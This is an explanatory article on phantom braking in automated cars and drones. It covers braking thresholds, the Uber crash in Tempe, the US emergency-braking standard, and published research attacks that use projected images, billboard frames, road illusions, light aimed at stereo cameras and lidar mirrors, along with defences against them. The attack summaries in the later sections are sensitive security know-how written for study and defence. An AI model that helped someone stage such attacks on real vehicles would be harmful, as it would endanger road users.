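If a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, the threshold is 50 percent. If a miss is 1,000 times worse, the threshold is 1/1,001, or about 0.1 percent. A car that uses this lower threshold will brake for an obstacle that has a 0.2 percent chance of being real, and in 499 out of 500 such cases it will brake for nothing. Even a well-designed system will therefore brake for some phantoms, so a single false stop does not prove that the designers made a mistake.

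The factor of 1,000 is an assumption. C_F would be a thousandth of C_M if one false stop in 1,000 led to a rear-end crash as bad as the crash that a correct stop prevents, and the other 999 did no harm. With a motorcycle close behind, perhaps one false stop in ten would cause such a crash, and the threshold would rise to about 9 percent. A car that can detect the traffic behind it should therefore brake less readily when someone is following closely.

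The threshold also depends on the driver. If an attentive driver would deal with nine out of ten real obstacles anyway, a miss by the software does only a tenth as much harm on average, and the threshold rises from 0.1 percent to about 1 percent. A driverless car has no such backup, so it needs the 0.1 percent threshold.

The formula treats braking as all or nothing, but a car can also slow gently while it gathers evidence, as planners that use existence probabilities do. The formula also requires a real probability, and a detector's confidence score of 0.001 means a 0.1 percent chance only if the detector is well calibrated. Checking calibration at such low values takes a very large number of examples.

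### Why most activations can be false

Suppose a hypothetical car meets one true emergency per 100,000 km, its automatic emergency braking catches 95 percent of emergencies, and it brakes falsely once per 10,000 km. Over 100,000 km, it would make 0.95 correct activations and ten false ones on average, so only 8.7 percent of its activations (0.95/10.95) would be correct. Someone who drives 15,000 km a year would experience a false activation every eight months and a correct one about every seven years.

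Yet this imaginary system extremely rarely makes an error. It activates falsely once per 10,000 km, which is 200 hours of driving at an average of 50 km/h. A sensor that produces ten frames a second delivers 7.2 million frames in that time. The share of correct activations is low because emergencies are even rarer than errors. Catching every emergency instead of 95 percent would raise that share only to 9.1 percent. For half of all activations to be correct, false ones would have to be more than ten times rarer, or about one per 105,000 km.

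Bayes' rule describes the same effect for a single reading. The odds of an emergency after a sensor reading equal the odds before it, multiplied by how many times more common such a reading is in an emergency than otherwise. If the odds start at one to a million, even a reading that is 1,000 times more common in emergencies raises them only to one to 1,000, which just reaches the threshold for braking.

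The imaginary system is still well worth having. If a miss is 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm, the correct activations over 100,000 km prevent as much harm as 950 false alarms would cause, and the system produces only ten. But drivers judge the system by the activations they experience, which are mostly false alarms. A driver who switches AEB off after the third false alarm loses its protection in every later emergency, and C_F should include that risk.

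### The price of waiting

More evidence can reduce both kinds of error, and the simplest way to get it is to require an obstacle to appear in several consecutive frames before the system brakes hard. If random noise produced a phantom in one frame out of 1,000, independently each time, the chance of a phantom in three given consecutive frames would be one in a billion. But many phantoms persist from frame to frame. A steel plate or an overpass returns much the same echo a tenth of a second later, so waiting mainly removes phantoms that flicker.

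In the highway simulation from *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks*, 72.6 percent of the phantoms that triggered emergency braking lasted less than 0.3 seconds. Requiring an obstacle to persist for three consecutive frames cut false emergency braking by 63.7 percent. The researchers inserted the phantoms to imitate attacks and varied their durations, so the share of brief phantoms on real roads may be quite different.

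While it waits to brake, a car travelling at 65 miles per hour covers about 9 metres in 0.3 seconds and 29 metres in one second. Suppose it brakes at 8 m/s² and would have stopped just short of a stationary obstacle if it had reacted at once. If it starts braking d metres too late, it hits the obstacle at √(2 × 8 × d) metres per second. A wait of 0.3 seconds therefore leads to an impact at about 26 miles per hour, and a wait of one second to an impact at about 48 miles per hour.

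This drawback applies only to obstacles that appear late. A car at 65 miles per hour that detects a stopped lorry 150 metres ahead has more than three seconds before it must brake hard, enough for about 30 frames. It has almost no time when a pedestrian steps out from behind a parked van.

Waiting also works badly when the system loses track of a real object. In the same simulation, when the vehicle ahead vanished from the object list for more than 0.4 seconds, the car crashed in 27.3 percent of highway runs. The software treated the vehicle as a new object when it reappeared, and braking began 0.6 seconds late on average. A rule that counts consecutive frames would restart from zero and add more delay. Slowing the car whenever its detections became unstable reduced the crash rate to 9.4 percent but made journeys 6.8 percent longer.

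### The Uber crash in Tempe

At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, an automated test car hit Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across Mill Avenue in Tempe, Arizona. She died at the scene. The car was a Volvo XC90 that Uber had fitted with its own driving software, and an operator sat in the driver's seat to take over if the software failed. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates serious transport accidents in the United States, reports in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* that the road was dry and had street lighting.

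Smart Cities Dive reported that the system first detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was roughly 100 metres away. But the software did not classify her as a pedestrian, and switched its label for her back and forth between vehicle, bicycle and other. According to NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, the software stopped using an object's earlier positions to predict its path whenever the label changed. It therefore kept losing the evidence that she was walking steadily across the road. Uber had also not programmed it to account for pedestrians outside a crosswalk. The software calculated that a collision was imminent only 1.2 seconds before impact.

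At that point a safeguard against false alarms, which Uber's engineers called action suppression, held back any planned braking for one second. According to IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude*, they wanted to prevent unnecessary extreme manoeuvres. The delay gave the software time to check the hazard and the operator time to take over, but it left only 0.2 seconds before impact. The system was also designed not to brake fully when braking could no longer prevent a collision, so the car only began to slow gradually. The operator took the steering wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg at 39 miles per hour, and braked only after the impact.

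For a similar reason, Uber also disabled the Volvo's built-in AEB whenever its own software was driving. Connecticut Public (2018) quoted the NTSB's preliminary findings, in which Uber said it did not enable emergency braking under computer control "to reduce the potential for erratic vehicle behavior". The later finding of a one-second delay followed by limited braking is more precise, but in both accounts Uber tolerated misses by the software to avoid false alarms.

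That choice made sense only if the operator was watching the road, because an attentive operator makes a miss by the software much less dangerous. The operator was watching a video on a mobile device (Fortune, 2019). Less than five months earlier, Uber had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one. The NTSB named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause and listed Uber's inadequate safety management as one of the contributing factors.

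Braking at once, 1.2 seconds before impact, would probably have slowed the car from 43 miles per hour to less than 20 by the point of collision, assuming it took 0.2 seconds to build up braking of 8 m/s². But poor recognition was a larger failure than the delay. Uber told the NTSB that its revised software would have identified Herzberg correctly and started controlled braking more than four seconds before the original impact, nearly three seconds earlier than removing the delay alone would have allowed. Better recognition would also have given engineers less reason to add the delay, because they add such delays when they do not trust their detector. After the crash, Uber removed the delay and allowed hard braking even when it could only make a collision less severe.

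### What the American standard tests

Uber chose its own balance between the two errors. For ordinary new cars in the United States, NHTSA has set limits on both in Standard No. 127, the AEB rule issued in May 2024. The limits on misses are strict. In the test with a stationary vehicle ahead, a car must stop without contact from any speed up to 80 km/h on its own, and from up to 100 km/h when the driver also brakes. It must also avoid pedestrians at up to 65 km/h, depending on the scenario, and some of the scenarios are in the dark. Manufacturers asked NHTSA to pass cars that succeeded in, for example, five runs out of seven, but the agency refused. A car that avoided contact 99 percent of the time would have only a 37 percent chance of passing 100 runs in a row, so manufacturers have a strong incentive to make their systems brake readily.

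For false alarms, the Code of Federal Regulations prescribes two scenarios, both at 80 km/h in daylight. In one, the car drives over the steel trench plate. In the other, it drives between two stationary vehicles, side by side, whose nearest front wheels are 4.5 metres apart, so a car 1.9 metres wide has about 1.3 metres of clearance on each side. The second scenario could catch errors like the one in *GatedVLA with Camera-Based Emergency Braking*, where the software extended parked cars into the lane. Testers run both scenarios with and without pressing the brake pedal. In the runs with braking, they start pressing 1.1 seconds before the car reaches the plate or the gap, hard enough to slow it at 0.4 g. AEB can add force to a driver's braking, so these runs check that it does not turn an ordinary slowdown into an emergency stop.

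The 0.25 g limit on added braking permits noticeable phantom braking. A car that slowed at 0.2 g for three seconds would lose 13 miles per hour and still pass. The milder slowdowns that Tesla drivers reported would also pass.

The test conditions also exclude many of the triggers that drivers, manufacturers and researchers have reported. The track must have no bridges or signs overhead, and no other vehicles or stationary objects within 7.4 metres on either side of the car's path, except those used in the test. That rules out guardrails, which create radar ghosts, and large trucks in the next lane, which triggered the braking in Ford's pickups. Testers do not drive in rain, fog or smoke, or towards a low sun. The false-activation tests also do not reproduce the shadows in the Tesla complaints, or a motorcycle approaching from behind as in the Zoox crashes.

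Even a perfect result is weak evidence of how often a car brakes falsely in normal use. If false activations occur at random, a car has to drive about 30,000 km without one before a tester can be 95 percent confident that the true rate is below one per 10,000 km. Each run in the standard covers about 111 metres before the plate or gap.

NHTSA (2024) acknowledged most of this in its response to manufacturers' petitions. It called the two scenarios "certainly not comprehensive" but said it believed they were the most common ones and covered known engineering problems. It had too little data to estimate how often false activations happen, so it assumed they would be as frequent under the rule as in existing cars. It estimated the benefits at 17 to 21 times the costs and thought it unlikely that additional rear-end crashes would cancel them out. For everything else it would rely on investigations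 and recalls, which let it consider the circumstances of each case, though the Honda inquiries suggest that this process can be slow.

### The industry's objections and the proposed delay

The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, a manufacturers' association, argued that requiring cars to avoid contact in every run would force its members to make AEB more sensitive, causing more false braking. It submitted a simulation of the test in which a child steps out from behind parked vehicles. In one version, a car had to respond within 0.35 seconds to avoid contact, faster than a human driver behind it could react. A car that had to wait 0.3 seconds for confirmation would have almost no time left. Toyota objected that the high test speeds would require cars to brake earlier, before the system could determine what the driver ahead intended to do. Volkswagen made a similar point about pedestrians,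 who often change course on their own.

NHTSA replied that the companies had not provided data showing that false braking would increase. It described a false activation as at most an accidental engineering failure, not something the rule requires. That reply is too simple, because with the same sensors and software, a lower miss rate means more false alarms. Manufacturers can avoid that only by improving the detector, and there are signs that they can, at least for misses. NHTSA cited tests by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers, in which cars approached a stationary vehicle at 70 km/h. The share that avoided it in every run rose from 10 percent for model year 2023 to 56 percent for 2024. We can't tell from those figures whether the newer cars also brake falsely more often. The manufacturers are much better placed than NHTSA to find out,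 since they have access to their cars' braking records, so their failure to provide a false-braking rate weakens their case.

Toyota and Volkswagen also proposed allowing contact at up to 10 km/h. NHTSA calculated that this would mean one more death, 34 more moderate or serious injuries and 2,192 more minor injuries among pedestrians each year. It put the loss at $179.1 million, or 4.9 percent of the benefits of the pedestrian requirements. That is a reasonable estimate of what the stricter rule gains, but NHTSA had no comparable estimate of how much false braking the looser rule might prevent.

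The Alliance took the dispute to court in January 2025. The case has been on hold since that February, according to *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, 2026). On 24 November 2026, NHTSA proposed moving the deadline for large manufacturers from September 2029 to September 2031, and for small ones from 2030 to 2032. The title of its announcement, *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*, is misleading because the 2029 deadline stands until the agency adopts a final rule. NHTSA's administrator, Jonathan Morrison, said that the technology had not progressed as much as expected. In preliminary tests, model year 2025 cars had trouble consistently avoiding contact at high speed and in low light.

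These are problems with misses, but NHTSA is also asking for data on false braking and the dangers of unexpected braking, which it lacked in 2024. The proposed delay could help if manufacturers use the time to build better detectors instead of just lowering the threshold to pass. It would also postpone the two false-activation tests. Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, a campaign group, called the proposal "an unnecessary delay" (Perez, 2026, *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars*).

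Nearly all new cars will have AEB whatever happens to the deadline. IIHS's *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026) reports that the twenty manufacturers that promised in 2016 to install it in at least 95 percent of their light vehicles have now met the final target. But the promise only requires a system to reduce speed by 10 miles per hour in one of two tests, at 12 and 25 miles per hour, or by 5 in both. Most deaths and serious injuries occur at higher speeds, where a system has to decide from farther away and a false stop is more dangerous.

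### The crashes that AEB prevents

The best recent measurements come from PARTS, a partnership in which NHTSA and car manufacturers pool their data. Its January 2025 study matched 98 million vehicles, of 168 models from model years 2015 to 2023, with police reports from 16 states. WardsAuto reported that AEB reduced rear-end crashes by 49 percent. The reduction grew from 46 percent in model years 2015–2017 to 52 percent in 2021–2023, according to MITRE's *Largest Automatic Emergency Braking Study Finds Systems Improving Over Time*. AEB that can detect pedestrians reduced single-vehicle frontal crashes with pedestrians, cyclists and other people outside motor vehicles by only 9 percent.

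NHTSA expects the federal standard to improve on this. Its *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* estimates that the rule will save at least 362 lives and prevent or lessen 24,321 injuries a year. These are forecasts for systems that meet the new tests, whereas the PARTS figures describe past crashes.

The 49 percent does not include the harm from false braking, because AEB mostly prevents crashes in which the equipped car hits something ahead, while false braking causes crashes in which someone else hits the equipped car. The benefit and the harm can be compared roughly. Police recorded nearly 2.2 million rear-end crashes involving light vehicles in the United States in 2019. Spread evenly over some 260 million light vehicles, that is about 25,000 a year for a fleet the size of the three million Hondas in NHTSA's main inquiry. If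 AEB prevents half of those, it avoids about 12,000 crashes a year. NHTSA counted 47 crashes over several years that false braking in those Hondas may have caused. Even if 99 out of 100 such crashes went unreported, the total would be 4,700, well below the number AEB would prevent in one year.

Despite the crude assumptions, the margin is wide enough to justify AEB as a technology. It does not show that any particular model's rate of false braking is acceptable, because a car that brakes falsely ten times as often as its rivals could still prevent far more crashes than it causes.

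## Projected images, false laser returns and mirrors

An attacker can easily stop a car that brakes for an obstacle with a 0.2 percent chance of being real, because the false evidence only has to cross that low threshold. Security researchers have done this with projectors, screens, lasers and mirrors, mostly in simulation or at low speed on closed roads.

### Projections and billboards

In *Phantom of the ADAS*, Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues (2020) at Ben-Gurion University in Israel tested how commercial driver-assistance systems respond to projected images. They used a Tesla Model X with two generations of Tesla's driver-assistance hardware (HW 2.5 and HW 3) and the Mobileye 630, a device that warns the driver but does not control the car. Tesla's Autopilot braked when they projected a human figure onto the road, and the Mobileye gave the driver a false notification when they projected a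 road sign.

*Split-Second ‘Phantom’ Images Can Fool Tesla’s Autopilot*, a WIRED article reposted by Ben-Gurion University, reports that the projections worked at night, when they were visible. In a second round of tests, the team inserted a few frames of a stop sign into a video like those shown on digital billboards. A sign that appeared for 0.42 seconds (ten frames at 24 frames a second) reliably fooled the Tesla, and an eighth of a second (three frames) was enough to fool the Mobileye. Waiting 0.3 seconds for confirmation, which removed most false emergency braking in the highway simulation, would not have filtered out the 0.42-second sign.

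*Demo*, a short workshop paper by Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues, describes a test in which a 42-inch television in the middle of a campus road stood in for a billboard. The television played a fast-food advertisement in which a stop sign appeared in one corner for half a second, and Autopilot stopped the car in the road. The team did not test a highway billboard, which is much larger but also farther away and off to the side.

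The Tesla braked less for the projected figure than some accounts suggest. WIRED describes the car as stopping for a phantom pedestrian, but the researchers' summary on Security Affairs gives a slowdown from 18 to 14 miles per hour. That is less than the 10 to 20 miles per hour that Tesla owners typically reported losing when their cars braked by accident. The summary also describes a more alarming result: projected lane markings led the car with the older hardware to cross the yellow line into the oncoming lane.

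The Model X also had radar and ultrasonic sensors, which should not have detected a body where the figure appeared. The researchers believe Tesla followed a "better safe than sorry" policy and trusted the camera alone, though they inferred this from the car's behaviour, without access to its software. Their explanation is reasonable for the pedestrian but fits the stop sign less well. Radar cannot read signs, and the television showing the sign was a solid object, so the other sensors could hardly have revealed that the sign was false.

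Charlie Miller, then in charge of autonomous-vehicle security at Cruise, told WIRED that cars with lidar would have resisted these attacks because lidar measures distance and is unaffected by pictures. He is probably right about a figure projected onto a flat road, but lidar would confirm only that a screen exists, not that the sign shown on it is real. The team didn't test any cars with lidar. Nassi replied that removing phantoms this way would probably cause some accidents, because the car would ignore everything its other sensors didn't confirm.

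Nobody appears to have published the same tests on a newer Tesla. The change from HW 2.5 to HW 3 did not solve the problem, and Tesla later dropped radar, a possible source of contradicting evidence. Its software has also changed a great deal since 2020, perhaps for the better. Tesla told the researchers that Autopilot is for fully attentive drivers who are ready to take over.

### A committee that checks for fakes

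Nassi and colleagues also developed a countermeasure, GhostBusters, that uses only the camera image. It consists of four small neural networks, each of which judges one cue:

- **Context.** The network receives the surroundings with the sign itself cut out, and estimates whether a sign belongs there. A signpost is a likely place and a treetop is not.
- **Surface.** Bricks or leaves may show through a projected sign.
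- **Light.** A projected sign usually gives off more light than a real one reflects.
- **Depth.** As the car moves, near and far parts of a scene shift by different amounts in the image. A picture on a wall shifts with the wall.

A fifth network combines their outputs and decides whether the sign is real. The team split the task because a single network would tend to rely on the easiest clue, such as brightness, and an attacker who could imitate that clue would defeat the check.

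GhostBusters recognised 99.4 percent of the phantoms in the team's test and rejected no real signs. An earlier version without the depth network had an area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC) of 0.99. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen phantom gets a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen real object, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

The result is impressive for a narrow task. The team trained and tested the networks on road signs filmed at night, so the 99.4 percent does not cover projected pedestrians or screens in daylight. The zero rate of wrongly rejected signs is also uncertain, because a limited test can easily miss a rare error. A large fleet passes millions of real stop signs, and a car could drive past any that it wrongly rejects.

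### Distorted pictures on the road

A picture on the road surface would not need a projector or darkness. In *PHANTOM*, Shuvo and Hossain (2025) designed images that look stretched from most positions but resemble a three-dimensional vehicle from the height and distance of an approaching car's camera. Pavement artists use the same effect to paint what look like holes in the ground. Shuvo and Hossain call this a physical attack because someone could paint or print the image, but all their results come from simulation.

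Shuvo and Hossain tested the image on four widely used detectors in the driving simulator CARLA. The detectors began to mistake it for a vehicle within about ten metres. Shuvo and Hossain reported a success rate of over 90 percent under optimal conditions, but the average over distances from 3 to 9 metres was 71 percent in sunshine, 63 percent at night and 56 percent in rain. The choice of detector made a bigger difference than lighting or weather. The average was 71 percent for the most vulnerable detector, a little over half for two others and 27 percent for the fourth.

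Shuvo and Hossain consider the short range especially dangerous because it leaves the car no time for a safe manoeuvre. That would be true of a real obstacle, but a car can drive over a picture without harm. The danger comes from the speed it loses by braking. At 50 miles per hour, a car covers ten metres in 0.45 seconds. If it braked at 8 m/s² throughout, it would lose about 8 miles per hour before it reached the picture, and more if the software kept braking afterwards. At 20 miles per hour, it could stop in five metres. The attack would therefore work best in slow city traffic, where a rear-end crash does less damage.

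The study also includes a simulation in which a deceived connected car broadcasts an emergency warning to its neighbours. The extra messages delayed other safety information. With 60 vehicles, the age of a car's latest information just before the next update rose from 170 to 287 milliseconds, and with 120 vehicles it rose to 321. The simulation assumes that one car's camera is enough to trigger the broadcast, but engineers could require a second source of evidence first.

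### False distances for drones

Many drones find obstacles with a stereo camera, which has two lenses side by side. Software looks for the same point in both images and calculates its distance as

Z = fB / (x₁ − x₂),

where f is a constant of the camera, B is the distance between the lenses, and x₁ − x₂ is the difference in the point's horizontal position. Suppose fB is 84 when positions are in pixels and distances in metres. A point that differs by 12 pixels is then seven metres away, and one that differs by 84 pixels is one metre away. The formula gives the right distance only if the software has matched the same point in both images.

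In *DoubleStar*, Zhou, Yan and colleagues (2021) aimed two light sources at the lenses of a stereo camera. The software matched two different bright spots, or two reflections inside the lenses, as if they were one object, and so calculated the distance to an obstacle that did not exist.

Their main target was a DJI Phantom 4 Pro V2, a commercial drone whose obstacle avoidance overrides the pilot. In daylight, with the lights seven metres away, the drone registered an obstacle at half a metre. In flight, it stopped and hovered while the pilot was still pushing the stick forward. When the drone was following a subject in a mode that lets it steer around obstacles, the researchers made it drift off its path, and they could shake it from side to side by moving the lights.

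The published ranges, 15 metres at night and eight by day, need qualification. At 15 metres, the false reading was 16 metres, but the drone reacts only to obstacles nearer than six. The researchers produced a reading that near from at most 13 metres away. The drone was also an easy target because it flew at one metre per second, two to three metres above the ground. The attack worked in rain, snow and wind, but the researchers warn that it could fail if the drone flew fast or high, or in surroundings brighter than about 4,000 lux. Direct sunlight can be more than ten times as bright.

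An extra sensor did not necessarily help. Zhou and colleagues also attacked an Intel RealSense camera, which combines stereo images with a projected infrared pattern. The false obstacle remained in every test that used both, probably because the attackers' light washed out the pattern. Both methods depend on light, so one disturbance could disrupt both. The researchers thought a different kind of sensor, such as lidar, might defeat the attack.

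In 2016, Drew Davidson and others published an attack on the camera underneath a drone. A drone holding its position compares successive images of the ground to detect drift. If an attacker makes the ground appear to move, the drone corrects for a drift that never happened and flies off. The attack worked from up to three metres away. It creates false motion instead of a false object, but it exploits the same weakness, because the software has no independent check on why the image changed.

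### Injected laser pulses

A lidar sensor can register a pulse from another laser as an echo if it arrives at the right moment. A pulse that arrives 100 nanoseconds after the sensor fires produces a point 15 metres away, regardless of what is there. To imitate a car, an attacker has to deliver many such pulses, each timed to match the direction in which the sensor is measuring. This requires precise synchronisation and a clear line of sight to a sensor that is usually moving.

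Newer lidars make it much harder to inject false returns. *MirrorGuard* (Bouferroum, Alla and colleagues, 2026) notes that these sensors randomly vary the timing of their pulses and mark the pulses with a recognisable signature, and it considers synchronised injection impractical against such sensors. If the timing varies by 100 nanoseconds and the attacker can't predict it, the false points scatter over 15 metres of depth and no longer resemble the back of a car. Older sensors without these features are more exposed.

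Engineers can also check whether a supposed object behaves like a solid body. A real car blocks laser pulses, so the sensor should receive nothing from directly behind it. If points from the road or a wall keep arriving from there, the car is probably false. For a sensor at height H and an object of height h at distance D, the object should hide the road out to a distance of

D × H / (H − h).

If a lidar is two metres above the road and a 1.5-metre-high car is 20 metres ahead, the car should hide the road behind it out to 80 metres from the lidar. A fake car fails this test if the attacker adds the car's points but leaves the road points behind it. Other checks test whether the object casts a shadow in the scan, or whether its points move consistently from one scan to the next.

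### Mirrors

A mirror can pass the same checks. Like the windows that cause accidental ghosts, it makes the sensor place a copy of a real object behind the glass. Random timing and signatures don't help, because the mirror reflects the sensor's own pulse. The mirror also blocks the direct view of everything behind it, so the space behind the phantom looks empty, as it would behind a solid object. Bouferroum and colleagues tried three published checks on recordings of a real mirror attack. Two missed all 191 phantoms, and the third did not separate them from real vehicles.

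In *Seeing is Deceiving*, Yahia, Alla and colleagues (2025) placed mirrors beside the route of a Kia Soul that was driving itself with Autoware, an open-source driving system. With a small mirror area, the detector reported an unknown object with low confidence. With more mirrors, it reported a car with 65 percent confidence, which rose to 74 percent with the largest mirror area. In every successful attack, the software stopped the Kia because it had detected the car's own reflection.

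These tests took place at 8 km/h on a campus, where a sudden stop endangers hardly anyone. Yahia and colleagues also report a rear-end collision in simulation, where the attacked car braked from just over 25 km/h to a standstill in about a second and the car behind hit it. In other real tests, they used a mirror to hide a traffic cone four metres in front of the lidar, so the same optical effect caused a missed detection instead of a phantom one.

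A thermal camera exposed the phantom because the place where the car seemed to stand was no warmer than its surroundings. This evidence is weaker on hot days, when objects and background have similar temperatures, or when rain or dirt covers the lens. Yahia and colleagues also proposed comparing lidar detections with those from cameras or radar. This would reveal a phantom that exists only in the lidar data, but other researchers have attacked cameras and lidar together.

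### MirrorGuard

Three members of the team behind the mirror attack also worked on MirrorGuard, a defence that needs no extra sensor. The software first searches each lidar scan for large, flat, upright surfaces that could be mirrors. It then examines the points that appear behind such a surface, using three facts about reflection:

1. The line from the sensor to a reflected point must pass through the outline of the mirror.
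2. The mirror is opaque, so a point behind it cannot be a direct return.
3. The pulse loses energy at the mirror twice. If the mirror reflects a share ρ of the light, the return is weaker by a factor of ρ².

In the real recordings, the phantoms were only 14 to 17 percent as bright as the background at the same distance, which is dimmer than the light lost at a good mirror would explain on its own. The software usually needs to find this evidence in about four scans before it deletes the points. The older checks test whether a supposed object blocks the view behind it, while MirrorGuard mainly tests whether something in front should have blocked the view of the object. MirrorGuard works with the finished points that ordinary lidars output, whereas Ikeda and colleagues needed the full record of returning light to remove ghosts.

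On nine real recordings, MirrorGuard removed 96.3 percent of the phantoms' points, and 98.3 percent of the points it removed belonged to phantoms. It deleted 483 of the 22.9 million other points. Bouferroum and colleagues then ran two common lidar detectors, CenterPoint and PointPillars, on the 216 real scans that contained a phantom. At a score threshold of 0.35, CenterPoint classified the phantom as a car in 13 scans and PointPillars did so in four, but neither did in any scan when MirrorGuard was used.

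A higher score threshold would have been a poor substitute. CenterPoint's highest score for a phantom was 0.705, and its median score for the real objects it detected was 0.70, so a threshold that rejected every phantom would also have rejected about half of those real objects.

Thirteen scans out of 216 still matter because Autoware stops for any obstacle in its path, including one it cannot classify. A simpler program that groups neighbouring points into obstacles detected the phantoms much more often. On the three recordings with the largest mirror area, it placed a phantom in or very near the car's path in 41 of 85 scans, and MirrorGuard reduced that to one.

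The researchers tested the effect on driving only in simulation. Autoware stopped for the phantom in all 20 drives without MirrorGuard and in none with it. In five more drives without MirrorGuard, a following car hit the Autoware car from behind every time, although the stops were short. There were no collisions in five drives with MirrorGuard.

MirrorGuard delays points in the direction of a suspected mirror. They reach the driving software 0.73 seconds after the scan, compared with 0.13 seconds for the rest. A car at 30 km/h travels about six metres in 0.73 seconds, and a real pedestrian in front of the suspected mirror would also appear late. Speed is also a problem. In two of ten simulated drives at 35 km/h, the phantom was visible in only three scans, and MirrorGuard did not remove it.

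The nine recordings also come from one place, one lidar and one driving speed, and the team set some of the software's fixed values to match this attack. An attacker who knows the method could try to make the phantom brighter, but when the researchers roughly doubled the brightness in the real data, MirrorGuard still removed 89 percent of the points. They did not test curved or moving mirrors, or the attack in rain and fog. They also leave open how well the method handles glass façades and wet roads, which produce similar reflections without an attacker. The evidence is good for a flat mirror at low speed, but no independent team has reproduced the results yet.

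### Attacks outside research

In their January 2020 preprint, Nassi's group wrote that attacks of this kind had "not yet been encountered in the wild". They thought the risk of being identified deterred attackers, and warned that hacked billboards and drones with projectors would reduce that risk. No documented case appears to have become public since. NHTSA has not attributed the braking to an attack in any of its findings on Tesla, Honda, Cruise or Zoox.

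This is weaker evidence than it seems. A projected image leaves nothing behind, and its victim would report that the car braked on an empty road, as thousands of owners have without any attacker. To tell an attack from an ordinary false detection, investigators would need the camera images or lidar points from the moment of braking. Location data could reveal a mirror left in one place, because many cars would brake there. But repeated braking at one place doesn't prove an attack, since trucks also brake repeatedly at the Kentucky overpass, where nobody suspects sabotage.

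Some of these attacks are much more practical than others. Attacking a drone with light means keeping the beam on a small moving target from a few metres away, which is hard to do unnoticed. Zhou and colleagues suggest that property owners could use the method to drive off drones that spy on them, which may be its more likely use. Mirrors cost tens of dollars and need no electronics, but they have to stand at the roadside without arousing suspicion, and they affect only vehicles that rely on lidar. The picture on the road would also be cheap, if it works outside a simulator.

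Someone who only wants to stop a car has easier options. Bouferroum and colleagues cite earlier research in which cardboard boxes beside the road made cautious driving software stop permanently. The boxes were real, so no check for phantoms would have helped. A hacked billboard is a more serious threat because the attacker could be anywhere and the same half-second image could affect every susceptible car that passed. It is also one of the few attacks that researchers have shown to work on a car sold to the public, although they showed this only with a television on a campus road.

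## What combining different sensors achieved

Most of these attacks fooled only one kind of sensor, and another kind could often have contradicted the false evidence, as the thermal camera did with the phantom in the mirror. Combining sensors should help against accidental phantoms for the same reason. How much it helps depends on what the software does when the sensors' readings conflict and how often the sensors are wrong at the same time.

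### Merging raw data or finished lists

In early fusion, the software combines raw or lightly processed sensor data before it looks for objects. *SoK* (Khan, Islam and Hasan, 2026), a review of 48 studies of attacks on automated cars, gives the example of projecting lidar points onto the camera image before a network extracts features from it. The network can then combine weak evidence from both sensors, such as a faint shape in the image at a spot where only three laser pulses returned. Early fusion takes a lot of computing power, and the software must know exactly how the sensors are positioned relative to each other.

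In late fusion, each sensor has its own detector, and the software merges the finished object lists. It might project each lidar box onto the image and, if it overlaps a camera box enough, treat the two as one object. Engineers can replace one detector without rebuilding the other, and they can write an explicit rule for an object that appears on only one list. An early-fusion network learns how to resolve such conflicts, so engineers can't look up what it will do. Many research systems merge at an intermediate stage, after a network has extracted features from each sensor's data but before it has detected any objects.

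Some fusion designs do little cross-checking. *CLOCs-R* (2026) describes CenterFusion, which attaches radar echoes to objects the camera has already detected and uses them to correct distance and speed. Speed errors fell sharply, but detection accuracy improved only slightly, because the radar could not add an object the camera had missed. Such a design also will not remove a camera phantom unless engineers add a rule for detections that have no radar echo.

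### How two reports combine

Bayes' rule handles a second sensor with one more multiplication:

odds after = odds before × (P(reading 1 if real) / P(reading 1 if not)) × (P(reading 2 if real) / P(reading 2 if not)).

Suppose each of two sensors gives a false alarm in 1 percent of situations without an obstacle and misses 5 percent of real obstacles. A sensor is then 95 times as likely to report an obstacle when there is one as when there isn't (0.95/0.01). If the odds of an obstacle start at 1 to 10,000, a report from one sensor raises the probability to 0.9 percent, and a report from the second as well raises it to 47 percent.

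If the other sensor detects nothing, the probability of a real obstacle drops to 0.05 percent. That is below the 0.1 percent threshold for braking when a miss is 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm, so the car should drive on. The right response also depends on the surroundings. On a street where obstacles are ten times as common, the same readings give a probability of 0.5 percent, and the car should brake.

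Engineers can also use a fixed rule:

| Rule | False alarms | Misses |
|---|---|---|
| One sensor alone | 1% | 5% |
| Both sensors must report the object | 0.01% | 9.75% |
| A report from either sensor is enough | 1.99% | 0.25% |

Suppose two sensors each have a 1% false-alarm rate and a 5% miss rate, and their errors are independent. If the system requires both sensors to detect an obstacle, the false-alarm rate falls to 0.01% (0.01 × 0.01), but the miss rate rises to 9.75% (1 − 0.95²) because the system misses an obstacle whenever either sensor does. If it accepts a detection from either sensor, the miss rate falls to 0.25% (0.05 × 0.05), but the false-alarm rate nearly doubles to 1.99% (1 − 0.99²).

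All these figures assume that the sensors err independently, meaning that an error by one makes an error by the other no more likely, whether or not an obstacle is there. If the second sensor instead repeats a fifth of the first one's false alarms, requiring both to report an obstacle gives a false alarm rate of 0.2 percent, twenty times what independence predicts. The Bayes calculation also changes, because once the first sensor has reported an obstacle, a report from the second is only 4.75 times as likely if the obstacle is real as if it is not (0.95/0.2). The second report therefore raises the probability of a real obstacle to about 4 percent, while software that assumed independence would still calculate 47 percent.

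### How often sensors err together

Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, tested the assumption of independent errors on neural networks that classify simple images, such as handwritten characters. Even when the networks had separate training data and different architectures, the correlation between their errors was close to 0.60, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means that they always err together. In the two-sensor example, the correlation is only 0.19 when the second sensor repeats a fifth of the first sensor's false alarms. At a correlation of 0.60, both sensors would give a false alarm in about 0.6 percent of situations, sixty times the rate predicted for independent errors.

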